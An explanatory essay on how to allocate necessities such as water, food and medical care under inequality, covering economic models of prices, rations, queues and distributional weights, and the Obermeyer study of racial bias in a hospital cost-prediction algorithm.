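Weitzman acknowledges that he holds supply fixed, though a higher price may bring more of the good to market. He compares a single price with a single ration, and grants that a well-chosen schedule of prices would do at least as well as either. He also ignores the revenue from sales, but warns that what happens to it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

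In the example, sales bring in $27 a head, which is exactly enough for each household to buy nine units at the market price. Selling the good and sharing out the proceeds equally is therefore the same as giving everyone a ration and letting them trade. Weitzman accepts that everyone prefers a ration they can sell to one they can't. A poor family that sells part of its ration does so because something else matters more to it that week. But trading may move the good away from people who need it, and he asks only whether it reaches them. He admits that this sets aside consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices decide what is good for them. His defence is that societies care about the distribution of some goods for its own sake, including basic food and shelter, medical assistance, education and legal aid.

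James Tobin, another economist, had defended this attitude in his 1970 essay *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*. According to a retrospective with the same title (Dimand, 2003), Tobin wanted to reduce poverty with a negative income tax, which pays cash to people whose incomes fall below a threshold and leaves relative prices to the market. He combined this with equal shares of the commodities essential to life, distributed outside the market.

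Whether cash alone can get essentials to the poor depends partly on how readily supply responds. Weitzman notes that Tobin considered this important in choosing between prices and quotas. When producers can easily make more bread, cash for the poor results in more bread. When a siege or a drought has fixed the supply, the extra cash mostly drives up the price, and a poor household can gain a loaf only by outbidding someone else. Enough cash would still solve the problem in Weitzman's model, because the market reaches exactly the ideal shares when λ is the same for everyone, but that would mean levelling the whole distribution of income to share out one good.

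### Redistributing through the market

A planner can combine prices, payments and lotteries instead of setting a single price or ration. Inequality-aware market design is the study of which combination would do the most good when the planner cannot see who is poor. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) models a market in which buyers and sellers trade an indivisible good. Each person privately knows how much they value the good and how much they value a dollar. The planner wants to maximise total utility but has to let people choose the option they like best. Their choices reveal only their willingness to pay, but a planner who knows how both values are distributed across the population can estimate how poor the people making each choice are on average.

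An earlier version of *Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) contains a case simple enough to work through by hand. There are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and in each group the value of the good is spread evenly between zero and one. The sellers are poorer, so a dollar is worth m units of utility to a seller and one unit to a buyer. Let m be 4.

- At the market-clearing price of 20 cents, 80 per cent of the sellers sell, and the total gain is 0.64 for each pair of buyer and seller.
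- If the planner fixes the price at 50 cents, only half the buyers still want the good. All the sellers want to sell, so a lottery chooses half of them. The gain rises to 0.875, because more money reaches people who value it four times as much.
- If the planner charges buyers 50 cents, pays sellers 12.5 cents and divides the difference equally among all the sellers, the gain is 1.

The gap between the two prices in the last arrangement, called a wedge, works like a tax on each sale. It works better than the fixed price because only the sellers who value the good least part with it, whereas the lottery also picks some who would rather have kept it. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research mentions the same drawback of rationing sellers, along with the valuable trades that a high price prevents. In the example, the share of buyers who get the good falls from 80 to 50 per cent.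 That is acceptable if, as the example assumes, all buyers are equally well off and those who drop out want the good least, but it could be disastrous for a staple food with many poor buyers.

In the general model, Dworczak and colleagues find that a wedge between buyers' and sellers' prices is best when one side of the market is poorer than the other. If there is enough inequality within one side, and people's market behaviour reveals it, the planner may do better to control the price and ration. Someone who will sell at a very low price is probably desperate for cash, so a price above the market-clearing level can direct money to the poorest sellers, even though not all of them can sell.

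Buying usually signals the opposite, because people who buy at a high price tend to be those to whom a dollar matters little. In the 2018 version, Dworczak and colleagues find that, under some technical conditions, a planner who can make lump-sum payments should never ration buyers, because the poorest people have dropped out of the market and only a payment will reach them. But if the planner cannot make such payments, rationing may be the best policy, since she can do little else for buyers. Relief agencies that distribute water or medicine are often in this position.

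### Why not just redistribute income?

Many economists think governments should fight poverty by taxing high incomes and giving money to the poor, and should leave the prices of goods alone. A bread subsidy also helps the rich, and it leads some people to eat bread that costs more to bake than it is worth to them.

In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under two assumptions, an income tax can achieve everything that taxes and subsidies on goods could, however much the planner cares about the poor. The assumptions are that people differ only in how much they can earn, and that how hard someone works does not affect how they would divide a given budget among goods. If both hold, anyone who spends heavily on health care does so because they have a high income. Taxing that income reaches them directly, while taxing health care also discourages treatment.

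People in this model never differ in need, the ε in Weitzman's equation. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, let people differ both in earning ability and in taste, a term that covers medical need as well as preference. They prove that an income tax is still enough if three conditions hold:

1. Tastes do not affect how much an extra dollar of income is worth to a person.
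2. The planner's welfare weights depend on people's earning ability and not on their tastes.
3. Tastes and earning ability are statistically independent.

Under the first two conditions, the planner has no reason to move money between people with different tastes. Under the third, she can't learn from people's purchases who can earn more. To prove the result, Doligalski and colleagues imagine that the planner can observe everyone's taste and set a separate income tax for each taste. She would choose the same tax for all of them, so she loses nothing if she can't observe tastes. If any of these conditions fails, interventions in goods markets can improve on the income tax.

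A subsistence need violates the first condition. Suppose treatment for an illness costs $10 a unit. A sick woman who cannot work would gain as much from one more unit as from $30 of ordinary spending, but she has already spent everything above what she needs for food and rent. An extra dollar would buy her a tenth of a unit, which is worth $3 to her. To someone who can already afford all the treatment they want, an extra dollar is worth only $1. Her purchases distinguish her from healthy people who cannot work, but her income does not, so the income tax cannot target her.

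The best policy in this model is to sell small quantities below cost and charge more than cost for anything beyond them. If the planner lowers the price by 1 per cent, from $10 to $9.90, every patient in the woman's position gets about 1 per cent more treatment. The subsidy also causes some waste, because people who value a unit at between $9.90 and $10 now buy it. Few people fall in that range, and each unit they buy wastes at most ten cents. Halving the subsidy would halve the gain but cut the waste to about a quarter, so the gain outweighs the waste when the subsidy is small enough.

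Only people with earnings can afford the larger quantities, so they help to fund the subsidy by paying the higher price. A government could run the scheme by offering everyone a basic amount of treatment or its value in cash, and taxing further purchases. It would include high earners in this offer because the income tax in the model already takes everything they gain by working, and some would stop working if they lost the subsidy too.

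The model is very simple. It has two levels of earning ability, and people at the lower level cannot earn anything. When Doligalski and colleagues replace the strict subsistence level with smoothly diminishing marginal utility, they cannot fully solve for the best policy, but its main features remain. The subsistence argument also assumes that the economy is too poor to lift everyone above subsistence. If it could, the first condition would hold again and treatment should sell at cost.

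Doligalski and colleagues point out that their argument would apply just as well to someone who intensely wants a yacht. To avoid this, they suggest giving less weight to people whose overall well-being is already high. The patient is badly off as well as eager for treatment, while the yacht buyer is presumably doing fine. This seems right, but it means the case for subsidising a necessity depends on a judgement about people's overall condition as well as on the marginal utility of a dollar.

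The planner should subsidise a good if poor people tend to want it more than rich people do, or if she gives extra weight to those who want it. She should tax it if its buyers are mostly people with low welfare weights. The standard objection assumes that someone is setting the income tax well. Weitzman observes that the compensation needed to make markets better for everyone is "practically never paid", and a program that distributes one tanker of water cannot pay it either.

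### The case for prices

The strongest argument for prices is that they use information that households have and no planner has, such as a leaking cistern or a relative who is coming to stay. In Weitzman's model, the loss from the price does not depend on V[ε], the variance of needs, because people with the same income divide the good among themselves in exactly the right way however widely their needs vary. If needs in the unequal society varied twice as much, with households four units above or below the average, the loss from equal rations would rise from 4 to 16. The loss from the price would still be 9, so the price would do better despite the inequality.

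Prices also discourage people from exaggerating their need. If a program gave out water in proportion to the need people reported, a sensible household would report as much as it thought the program would accept. If the program charged for water instead, the household would have to give up something else to get another litre. This deters rich households less, because a dollar is a smaller sacrifice for them, but it affects everyone who has better uses for the money.

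The effect on supply may matter most. Suppose producers in the unequal society supply 6 units a head if they receive nothing, and one more unit a head for each dollar of the price. At $3 they supply the original 9 units. If the government seizes the good and rations it without paying them, each household gets only 6 units. Measured against the ideal shares of the larger supply, the loss from rationing rises from 4 to 13, because each household now gets three fewer units. The loss from the price is 9, so rationing is worse even in a very unequal society.

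A government can avoid this by paying producers more than it charges households. It could buy all 9 units at $3 each and distribute them free, which would cost $27 a head in taxes. The supply argument is therefore decisive against simply capping prices, but weaker against public purchase followed by rationing. Whether planners could set the right prices for producers without a market to guide them is a much larger question.

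### Finding need without payments

Agencies that will not or cannot charge for a necessity need another way to learn who would benefit most. One option is to make people queue, travel or fill in forms, in the hope that only those who need the good will bother. Economists call a deliberate inconvenience of this sort an ordeal.

Suppose there are 50 canisters of water for 100 households. Half of the households would wait up to five hours for a canister, and half would wait only one hour. The queue grows until the wait is just over an hour, when the second group gives up. All the canisters then go to the first group, which values them more. The total benefit is worth 250 hours of waiting, and subtracting the 50 or so hours spent in the queue leaves about 200. A lottery would give half the canisters to each group, for a benefit of 150 hours with no waiting.

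The queue can also be pure waste. If all 100 households are willing to wait up to three hours, the queue grows until the wait is three hours, and those who get a canister have used up its whole value by standing in line. The lottery would again have produced a benefit of 150 hours. The hours people spend in a queue are of no use to anyone else, unlike money paid for water, which goes to another person.

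Willingness to wait has a similar problem to willingness to pay, because the time someone will wait is the benefit of the good divided by the burden of an hour's wait to them. Rationing by waiting may be fairer to the poor than a price, because many of them, like the Kenyan households that walked to cleaner springs, have less cash to spare than time. But an hour of standing is a heavy burden for someone who is ill or carrying a baby, and such people often need the water most.

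*Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) distinguishes systems in which people can resell what they receive from those in which they can't. If they can, people with time to spare may queue for canisters of water and sell them to people with money. The poor then earn some cash, but the water goes to much the same households as if it had been sold at a price.

A planner can also learn from what people choose when everything is free, but Tokarski (2026), in *Targeting Without Transfers*, proves that these choices reveal only how strongly people prefer one good to another. Someone who values every good on offer twice as much as her neighbour does will rank every option in the same order as he does, so no menu of free options can separate them. These choices can still help if people who are less choosy also tend to be in greater need.

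Suppose an agency has 1,000 kilograms of rice and 1,000 of flour for 100 households. Fifty are in great need and don't mind which grain they get, so a kilogram of either is worth 10 to them. The other fifty are better off and choosier. Half prefer rice and half prefer flour, and a kilogram is worth 4 to them if it is their favourite and 1 if it is not. The agency could let each household take 20 kilograms of one grain, for a total benefit of 14,000. Or it could offer a choice between 16 kilograms of one grain and a mixed parcel with 12 kilograms of each. The households in great need take the larger mixed parcel, and the choosier ones take 16 kilograms of their favourite. This uses the same supplies and raises the total benefit to 15,200.

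The same menu does harm if the choosy households are the needier ones. If they value their favourite grain at 10 a kilogram and the other at 2.5, while the flexible households value both at 4, the total falls from 14,000 to 12,800. Tokarski finds that offering each good separately is then often the best a planner can do, because mixtures reward only people willing to give up choice and there is no corresponding way to reward the choosy.

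Even when flexible people are needier, the link between flexibility and need has to be strong for a mixed parcel to increase the total benefit. The parcel gives most people some of a good that they like less, and the agency has to shrink everyone else's share to make the parcel larger. In the first example, suppose that the needy households value one grain at 10 and the other at 7. They still choose the parcel and are still much needier than the others, but the total benefit across all households is now 13,400, which is less than the simple menu would provide.

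Which pattern holds is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between goods. Tokarski cites research by Cook and colleagues on affordable housing in the United States, where poorer applicants were less selective about which home they got. He suggests that housing authorities offer a faster waiting list to applicants who agree to take any suitable home, alongside slower lists for particular developments. A family sleeping on a friend's floor may be unable to document how precarious its situation is, but can show it by joining the faster list. The same could work for food banks, some of which already bid for donations in an artificial currency. The pattern may be reversed in schools, where parents may insist on one specialised programme because their child has an unusual need for it.

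The agency has to learn the pattern another way, such as by visiting a sample of households, because the choices show only who is flexible. Tokarski's model also assumes that each further kilogram is worth as much as the last, which is reasonable for chances in a housing lottery but not for food when a family is near subsistence. The method also needs at least two goods. If a tanker carries only water, every household will choose the largest amount offered, unless the program can vary something else that matters to them, such as the day or place of delivery.

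## What happened when algorithms aimed at spending or revenue?

American hospitals face a problem like the relief agency's. Many run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments with their doctors. These programmes have too few places for everyone who might benefit, so hospitals use software to rank patients by how much help they are likely to need. Developers have usually trained this software to predict what each patient's care will cost in the coming year.

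### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest products of this kind. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unlike most outside researchers who study commercial algorithms, the team had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the medical records of the people it scored. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

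The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on other studies, the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

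To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A better algorithm would probably not achieve all of this increase, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year ahead, which nobody knows when the algorithm assigns scores.

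### Accurate about the wrong thing

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, costs later averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no fault with the algorithm.

The bias came from using cost as a measure of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White ones. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and next year's care will cost $10,000 for one and $8,200 for the other. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first patient higher. More data or a better model would not remove the bias, because the prediction is already correct.

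Low spending on these patients had more complicated causes than a low bid for water. Insured patients don't pay most of the bill, but they may have no transport to the clinic or be unable to take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and mistrust of doctors, and cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist care but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were treated late. The data can't show how much each cause contributed. But if part of the gap is unrelated to income, adjusting the spending figures for patients' incomes would not have removed that part.

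### Choosing another target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
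| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three models on its accuracy, yet the third selected nearly twice the proportion of Black patients that the first did. The second model still used spending, but counted only the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. That change closed more than half of the gap between the first and third models, so the choice of which spending to count greatly affects who is selected.

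Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the savings come mainly from preventing emergencies, and that the programmes increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost therefore seems a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about its budget. There is a reasonable argument for predicting total cost, since the most expensive patients may offer the largest savings, but it doesn't account for how much of their cost is avoidable.

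The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

In their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) use this case to illustrate "label bias", which arises when a model predicts a distorted measure of what matters. They think choosing a better target can fix it in at least some cases. But they warn against judging an algorithm by the share of each racial group it selects. In lung cancer screening, for instance, groups differ in their risk, so equalising their screening rates would mean scanning some people who are more likely to be harmed than helped and missing others who would benefit.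 On this view, the reason to change the hospital's target is that sicker patients would get the places, which would in turn raise the share of Black patients.

### What developers and regulators did next

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version of the product. The reduction was measured in a test on existing data, not in hospitals using a new version.

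The original study covered one algorithm at one hospital. The manufacturer's analysis makes it unlikely that the hospital was unusual, but it provides no evidence about competing products. Milliman (2020), which sells its own risk models, tested them against the study's definition of bias.

New York regulators responded to the study within days. They told Optum, the part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that sold the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identified the product as Impact Pro.

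In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. They had to comply by 1 May 2025, but staff changes and new priorities at HHS had left its enforcement plans unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*.

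In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended protection to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

A hospital that buys its software may find it hard to check for this kind of bias, because the check requires knowing what the model predicts. A separate federal rule required vendors of certified health software to provide a "model card" describing their AI tools. Healthcare Dive reported that the government was planning to drop this requirement less than a year after it took effect. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal from the office that certifies the software (ONC), presents the change as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers and providers.

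### Do the neediest patients benefit most?

Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target for a care management programme. A comatose patient cannot benefit from a call from a community health worker, but one call could keep a much healthier person out of hospital if an insurer has just refused to pay for their insulin. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

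In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption among adults on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The patients attended Providence health system clinics in Washington State. The company Waymark provided the care management, which included help with prescriptions, appointments, therapy, food and housing.

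The study covered the 9,266 patients in the top 30 per cent for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked these patients by risk. In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking them by predicted benefit, meaning how much the programme was expected to reduce a patient's chance of needing acute care, while the others continued to rank by risk. Staff received a monthly list of patients without knowing which method had produced it.

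To predict benefit, Sheth and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides patients into groups to find combinations of characteristics that go with a larger treatment effect. They trained it on earlier patients, comparing those who had engaged with the programme to those who had not. Unlike the cost algorithm, it used race as an input.

When Sheth and colleagues applied both methods to the same patients, the top thirds of the two lists had only 20.4 per cent of patients in common. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that people ranked highly for risk tended to have many chronic conditions and a history of hospital visits. Those ranked highly for benefit tended to have newer or milder illnesses, along with trouble getting or taking their medicines or a recent problem such as a lack of food.

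Sheth and colleagues compared the change in acute visits at the clinics that switched with the change at those that didn't. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the clinics and of anything that affected them all equally. They estimated that ranking by benefit prevented 92.4 visits per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one patient enrolled for one month), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 113. The estimate is about half the expected rate of 187.5.

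That is a very large effect for a change in the order of a list, especially since several randomised trials of care management have found no effect. The breakdown is also puzzling. Only 2,845 patients, or 31 per cent, completed even one appointment or conversation with the programme, and the estimated reduction for them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If they were enrolled for about as long as everyone else, they account for a reduction of about 64 across the whole group. The remaining 28 would have to come from patients who never engaged. A voicemail or text message may have helped some of them, or something else may have changed at the clinics that switched.

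Random assignment would have made the second explanation much less likely, but Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch, based on how ready the clinics were and whether they had enough past data. Before the switch, the two groups had almost identical visit rates that followed similar trends. The researchers also found no difference among lower-risk patients, who were not eligible for outreach. This is evidence against a change that affected everyone at those clinics, but a new service for high-risk patients could still have produced the result. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully account for the result if it was associated with both the choice of clinics and the number of visits by a factor of 1.5. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, which earns money when patients make fewer acute visits and might profit from the algorithm.

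Sheth and colleagues report that the effect did not differ by race or ethnicity. They estimated reductions of 106.1 visits per 1,000 member-months for White patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 64.7 for Black patients. The confidence interval for Black patients runs from 15 to 114, so the effect for them could have been equal or much smaller. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that Black patients benefited from the change than that they benefited as much as other patients.

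A benefit target can also repeat the cost algorithm's mistake. This one counts only acute visits prevented, so people who stay at home when ill, because the hospital is far away or they do not trust it, have few visits to prevent and may appear to have little to gain. Coots and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that predict how many years of life a lung scan will add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of poverty, so such a model may give their scans a lower value.

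Every patient in the study was already at high risk, so it does not show that hospitals can ignore need. The clinics determined eligibility by need, then ranked eligible patients by benefit. Anyone who thinks the sickest have a special claim could still fill some of the places in order of need, as the British liver scheme does for its most urgent patients.

### When revenue is the goal

The hospital wanted to find sick patients and used money as a proxy, whereas a company that sells a necessity is trying to make money. Its pricing software may work as intended and still keep the product from people who need it.

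Suppose a seller has 100 canisters of water for 100 households. Twenty-five households would pay up to $10 for a canister, and the other 75 up to $2. The seller would take $200 by selling every canister at $2, but $250 by selling only 25 at $10, so software that maximises revenue will leave 75 canisters unsold. A rival with its own stock would probably force the price back towards the market-clearing $2, but in an emergency there may be no rival.

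If the software could estimate what each household would pay, it would charge the first group $10 and the second $2. Revenue would rise to $400 and every household would get water. Charging people different prices can help the poor if those who pay more are rich. But a household may also be willing to pay $10 because it has a sick child and no car to reach another shop. Software that maximises revenue would treat this household the same as a rich one, since both bring in the same amount.

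Charging everyone the same price can also hurt poor households. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on American retail chains by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow as evidence that national pricing makes poorer households pay more. A chain that set prices by neighbourhood might charge less where incomes are low, but more where customers have nowhere else to shop.

More recent disputes concern software that varies prices between customers or coordinates them between sellers. In December 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published a test in which volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same shops at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service, and many saw different prices. Instacart said these were randomised price tests that did not use shoppers' personal data, and it ended them later that month. The Consumer Reports test did not show that poorer customers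 paid more.

The best-known case about rent is the US Department of Justice's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing and blamed high rents on a shortage of housing. In 2025, without admitting liability, it agreed to a proposed settlement that limited its use of such data. The lawsuit therefore did not establish how much the software had added to rents.

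RealPage's reply is partly right, because no change to the software can house 100 families in 80 flats. But a shortage doesn't rule out collusion. Landlords who coordinate can raise rents further and leave some flats empty, just as the seller left canisters unsold.

The argument from supply is stronger for transport in an emergency. Suppose 100 people want to leave a flooded district. At the usual fare of $10, 40 drivers are willing to go there and each take one passenger. At $30, 70 are, so capping the fare at $10 would strand 30 more people. A city could get the same 70 rides by paying each driver $30 and charging passengers $10, which would cost it $1,400 and let it fill the seats in order of urgency. If blocked roads keep more drivers from getting in, the higher fare adds no seats.

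### Maximising welfare instead of accuracy

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, propose that developers of algorithms that affect people should aim to maximise social welfare as well as accuracy. Their formula is a weighted version of the sum that the tanker's program maximised:

**welfare = average over people of w(x) · u(x, y; π)**

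Here x is the data the system has about a person, and y is the outcome it has to predict, such as whether they will fall ill. The policy π determines who gets what. The utility u is how much the person gains under that policy, and w is the weight a planner gives to that gain.

Rosenfeld and Xu show that maximising accuracy is a special case of this formula, in which everyone has the same weight and gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. These are strange assumptions for a necessity. Suppose a clinic tests two models on 100 patients. The first makes five mistakes, all about patients who will die without treatment. The second makes ten, all about patients with colds. The first is more accurate, but the second is better by any sensible measure of welfare.

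The proposal requires much more information than ordinary machine learning. A developer has to know how much each person would gain from each possible allocation, and somebody has to choose the weights. The developer also has to predict how people will respond. In Rosenfeld and Xu's example, a school trains a model to select students for extra help with an exam. Some of the selected students may turn the help down, leaving places unused, while others may learn how to look like good candidates. The model also predicts only whether the help will work, not how much passing the exam matters to each student.

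People may exaggerate when asked what they would gain, so Rosenfeld and Xu suggest using tools from economics that handle private information, including auctions. But even honest bids depend on how much money bidders have, so auctioning necessities brings back the problem the welfare formula was supposed to avoid.

Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge other objections, including the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's and the need for a central planner. They offer no experiments. Their formula also cannot prevent a bad choice of target. A hospital could substitute predicted spending for u, give everyone the same weight, and get the same ranking as the cost algorithm.

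They also recognise that many companies will continue to maximise revenue, and want algorithms that let a planner, such as a regulator, trade some revenue for welfare. The seller with 100 canisters would lose $50 by charging everyone $2 instead of $10, but 75 more households would get water. A planner who thought each extra delivery was worth more than 67 cents in lost revenue would choose the lower price.

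## Can the money measure be repaired by weighting people's dollars?

The simplest repair keeps the bids but multiplies each one by a number that is larger for poorer people. Economists call these numbers distributional weights and usually calculate them from income:

**weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η**

The reference income is often the national median. The exponent η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which the marginal utility of money falls when income rises by 1 per cent. If η is zero, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and every weight is one. If η is one, doubling a person's income halves what a dollar is worth to them, as in the logarithmic model of the poor man and the rich woman.

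If the reference income is $30 a day and η = 1, the man on $3 gets a weight of 10 and the woman on $300 gets 0.1. His bid of 6.7 cents for a litre becomes 67 cents, and her bid of 18 cents becomes 1.8 cents. His weighted bid is 37 times hers, and a litre would do him 37 times as much good. Any other reference income would give the same ratio, because changing it multiplies both weights by the same factor.

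The program would rank the man first with any η above about 0.22, so a rough value is enough to decide who gets the next litre. The size of his advantage is much more sensitive to the exact value. With η = 1.5 the ratio would be 370 to 1, which is ten times too high if the logarithmic model is right.

In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg use the term "utility-weights" for weights that correct this bias in willingness to pay. These weights count equal gains in well-being equally, whoever receives them, so anyone who thinks a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off needs a further weight.

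### What income leaves out

Suppose a second man also has $3 a day and 20 litres of water, but must spend $2 a day on insulin. With only $1 left for everything else, he bids 2.2 cents for a litre. The litre would do him as much good as it would the first man, but the formula gives both men a weight of 10 because their incomes are the same. His weighted bid is therefore 22 cents instead of 67, and the program understates the litre's value to him by a factor of three. Changing η would not help, because the two men would still have equal weights.

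The program could subtract the cost of insulin from his income before it calculates the weight, which would give him the correct weight of 30. But it would also need data on other people's rent, debts and sick relatives, and somebody would have to decide which expenses are unavoidable. Official methods usually adjust income for the number of adults and children in a household, which distinguishes a single person from a family of four but doesn't distinguish these two men.

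Weights also can't rescue a bid of zero, because multiplying nothing by 10 or 1,000 still gives nothing.

Another problem is that weights become very high at very low incomes. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a guide for analysts from an American research organisation, notes this but still recommends the method. Suppose a retired couple live comfortably on savings and have a recorded income of 10 cents a day. With η = 1 their weight is 300, so they will outbid almost anyone. An optimiser that searches for the highest weighted bids will quickly find households like this one. Capping the weights would reduce the couple's advantage, but the cap would also apply to people who really do live on 10 cents a day.

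Analysts often know only a group's typical income. Suppose three people live on $1, $3 and $5 a day. The median is $3, so the group's weight is 10. Their individual weights are 30, 10 and 6, which average about 15. If each person gains a dollar, the group weight understates the total benefit by about a third. Equitable Growth explains how to calculate better weights for groups, but also lists biases that remain whenever data are grouped.

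### How fast does the value of a dollar fall?

One way to estimate η is to ask people how happy they are and find the exponent that best relates their answers to their incomes. If happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, as it did on average in the data that Capra and Kniesner discuss, η is one.

Other methods infer η from choices. With η = 1, a person should accept a coin toss that will either double their income for life or cut it by less than half. With η = 2, they should refuse if the cut is larger than a third, because the extra income would be worth less to them. Researchers can look for similar trade-offs in what people pay for insurance, or in how much they save for years when they expect to be richer or poorer. Some infer η from how steeply governments tax high incomes.

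Weights estimated from people's choices about risk and saving can be wrong, because a person may refuse a gamble out of fear of losses or save little out of impatience. More fundamentally, these choices show only how the value of a dollar changes for one person. Using them to compare two people assumes that both share the same scale.

*Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, from Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, gives a range of plausible values for the elasticity of marginal utility. The Treasury had assumed 1.0 in 2003. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated 1.3 in 2008, and Ben Groom and David Maddison combined several techniques in 2018 to get 1.5. The table shows the weights that these values imply, and the weights for 1.4, which the United States government chose in 2023.

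| Income compared with the median | η = 1.0 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Half | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Double | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The choice of η hardly matters for a household on half the median income, but for a household on a tenth of the median, moving from the lowest estimate to the highest triples the weight on its dollars. A program that allocates necessities will often serve households this poor.

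### Weights in official guidance

British officials use the current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) to assess public spending proposals. It sets η at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence, and uses the national median as the reference income.

Suppose that for each household on half the median income that gains £1,000 from a scheme, one on the median income loses £1,500. Without weights, the scheme loses £500 per pair of households. With weights, the £1,000 counts as about £2,460, so the scheme gains £960. Analysts don't have to apply weights, but if they do, HM Treasury requires them to present both figures, so a minister can see that the case for the scheme depends entirely on the weights.

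The Treasury is not consistent about η. In February 2026 it was still using 1.0 to calculate how much less a pound would be worth to richer people in the future. It therefore assumed that the value of a pound falls more slowly with rising income between generations than between poor and rich people today. It has since published an independent review of the discount rate, the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

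The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to assess regulations. The 2023 version of its *Circular A-4* let agencies decide whether to analyse how a regulation affects different groups. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), weights were one of the new options in that version. OMB set η at 1.4.

An agency that used weights had to count both sides of any transfer. Suppose a regulation moves $100 from a household with twice the median income to one with half the median. The unweighted net benefit is zero. With weights, the gain counts as $264 and the loss as $38, for a net benefit of $226. Counting only the gain would overstate the benefit by $38.

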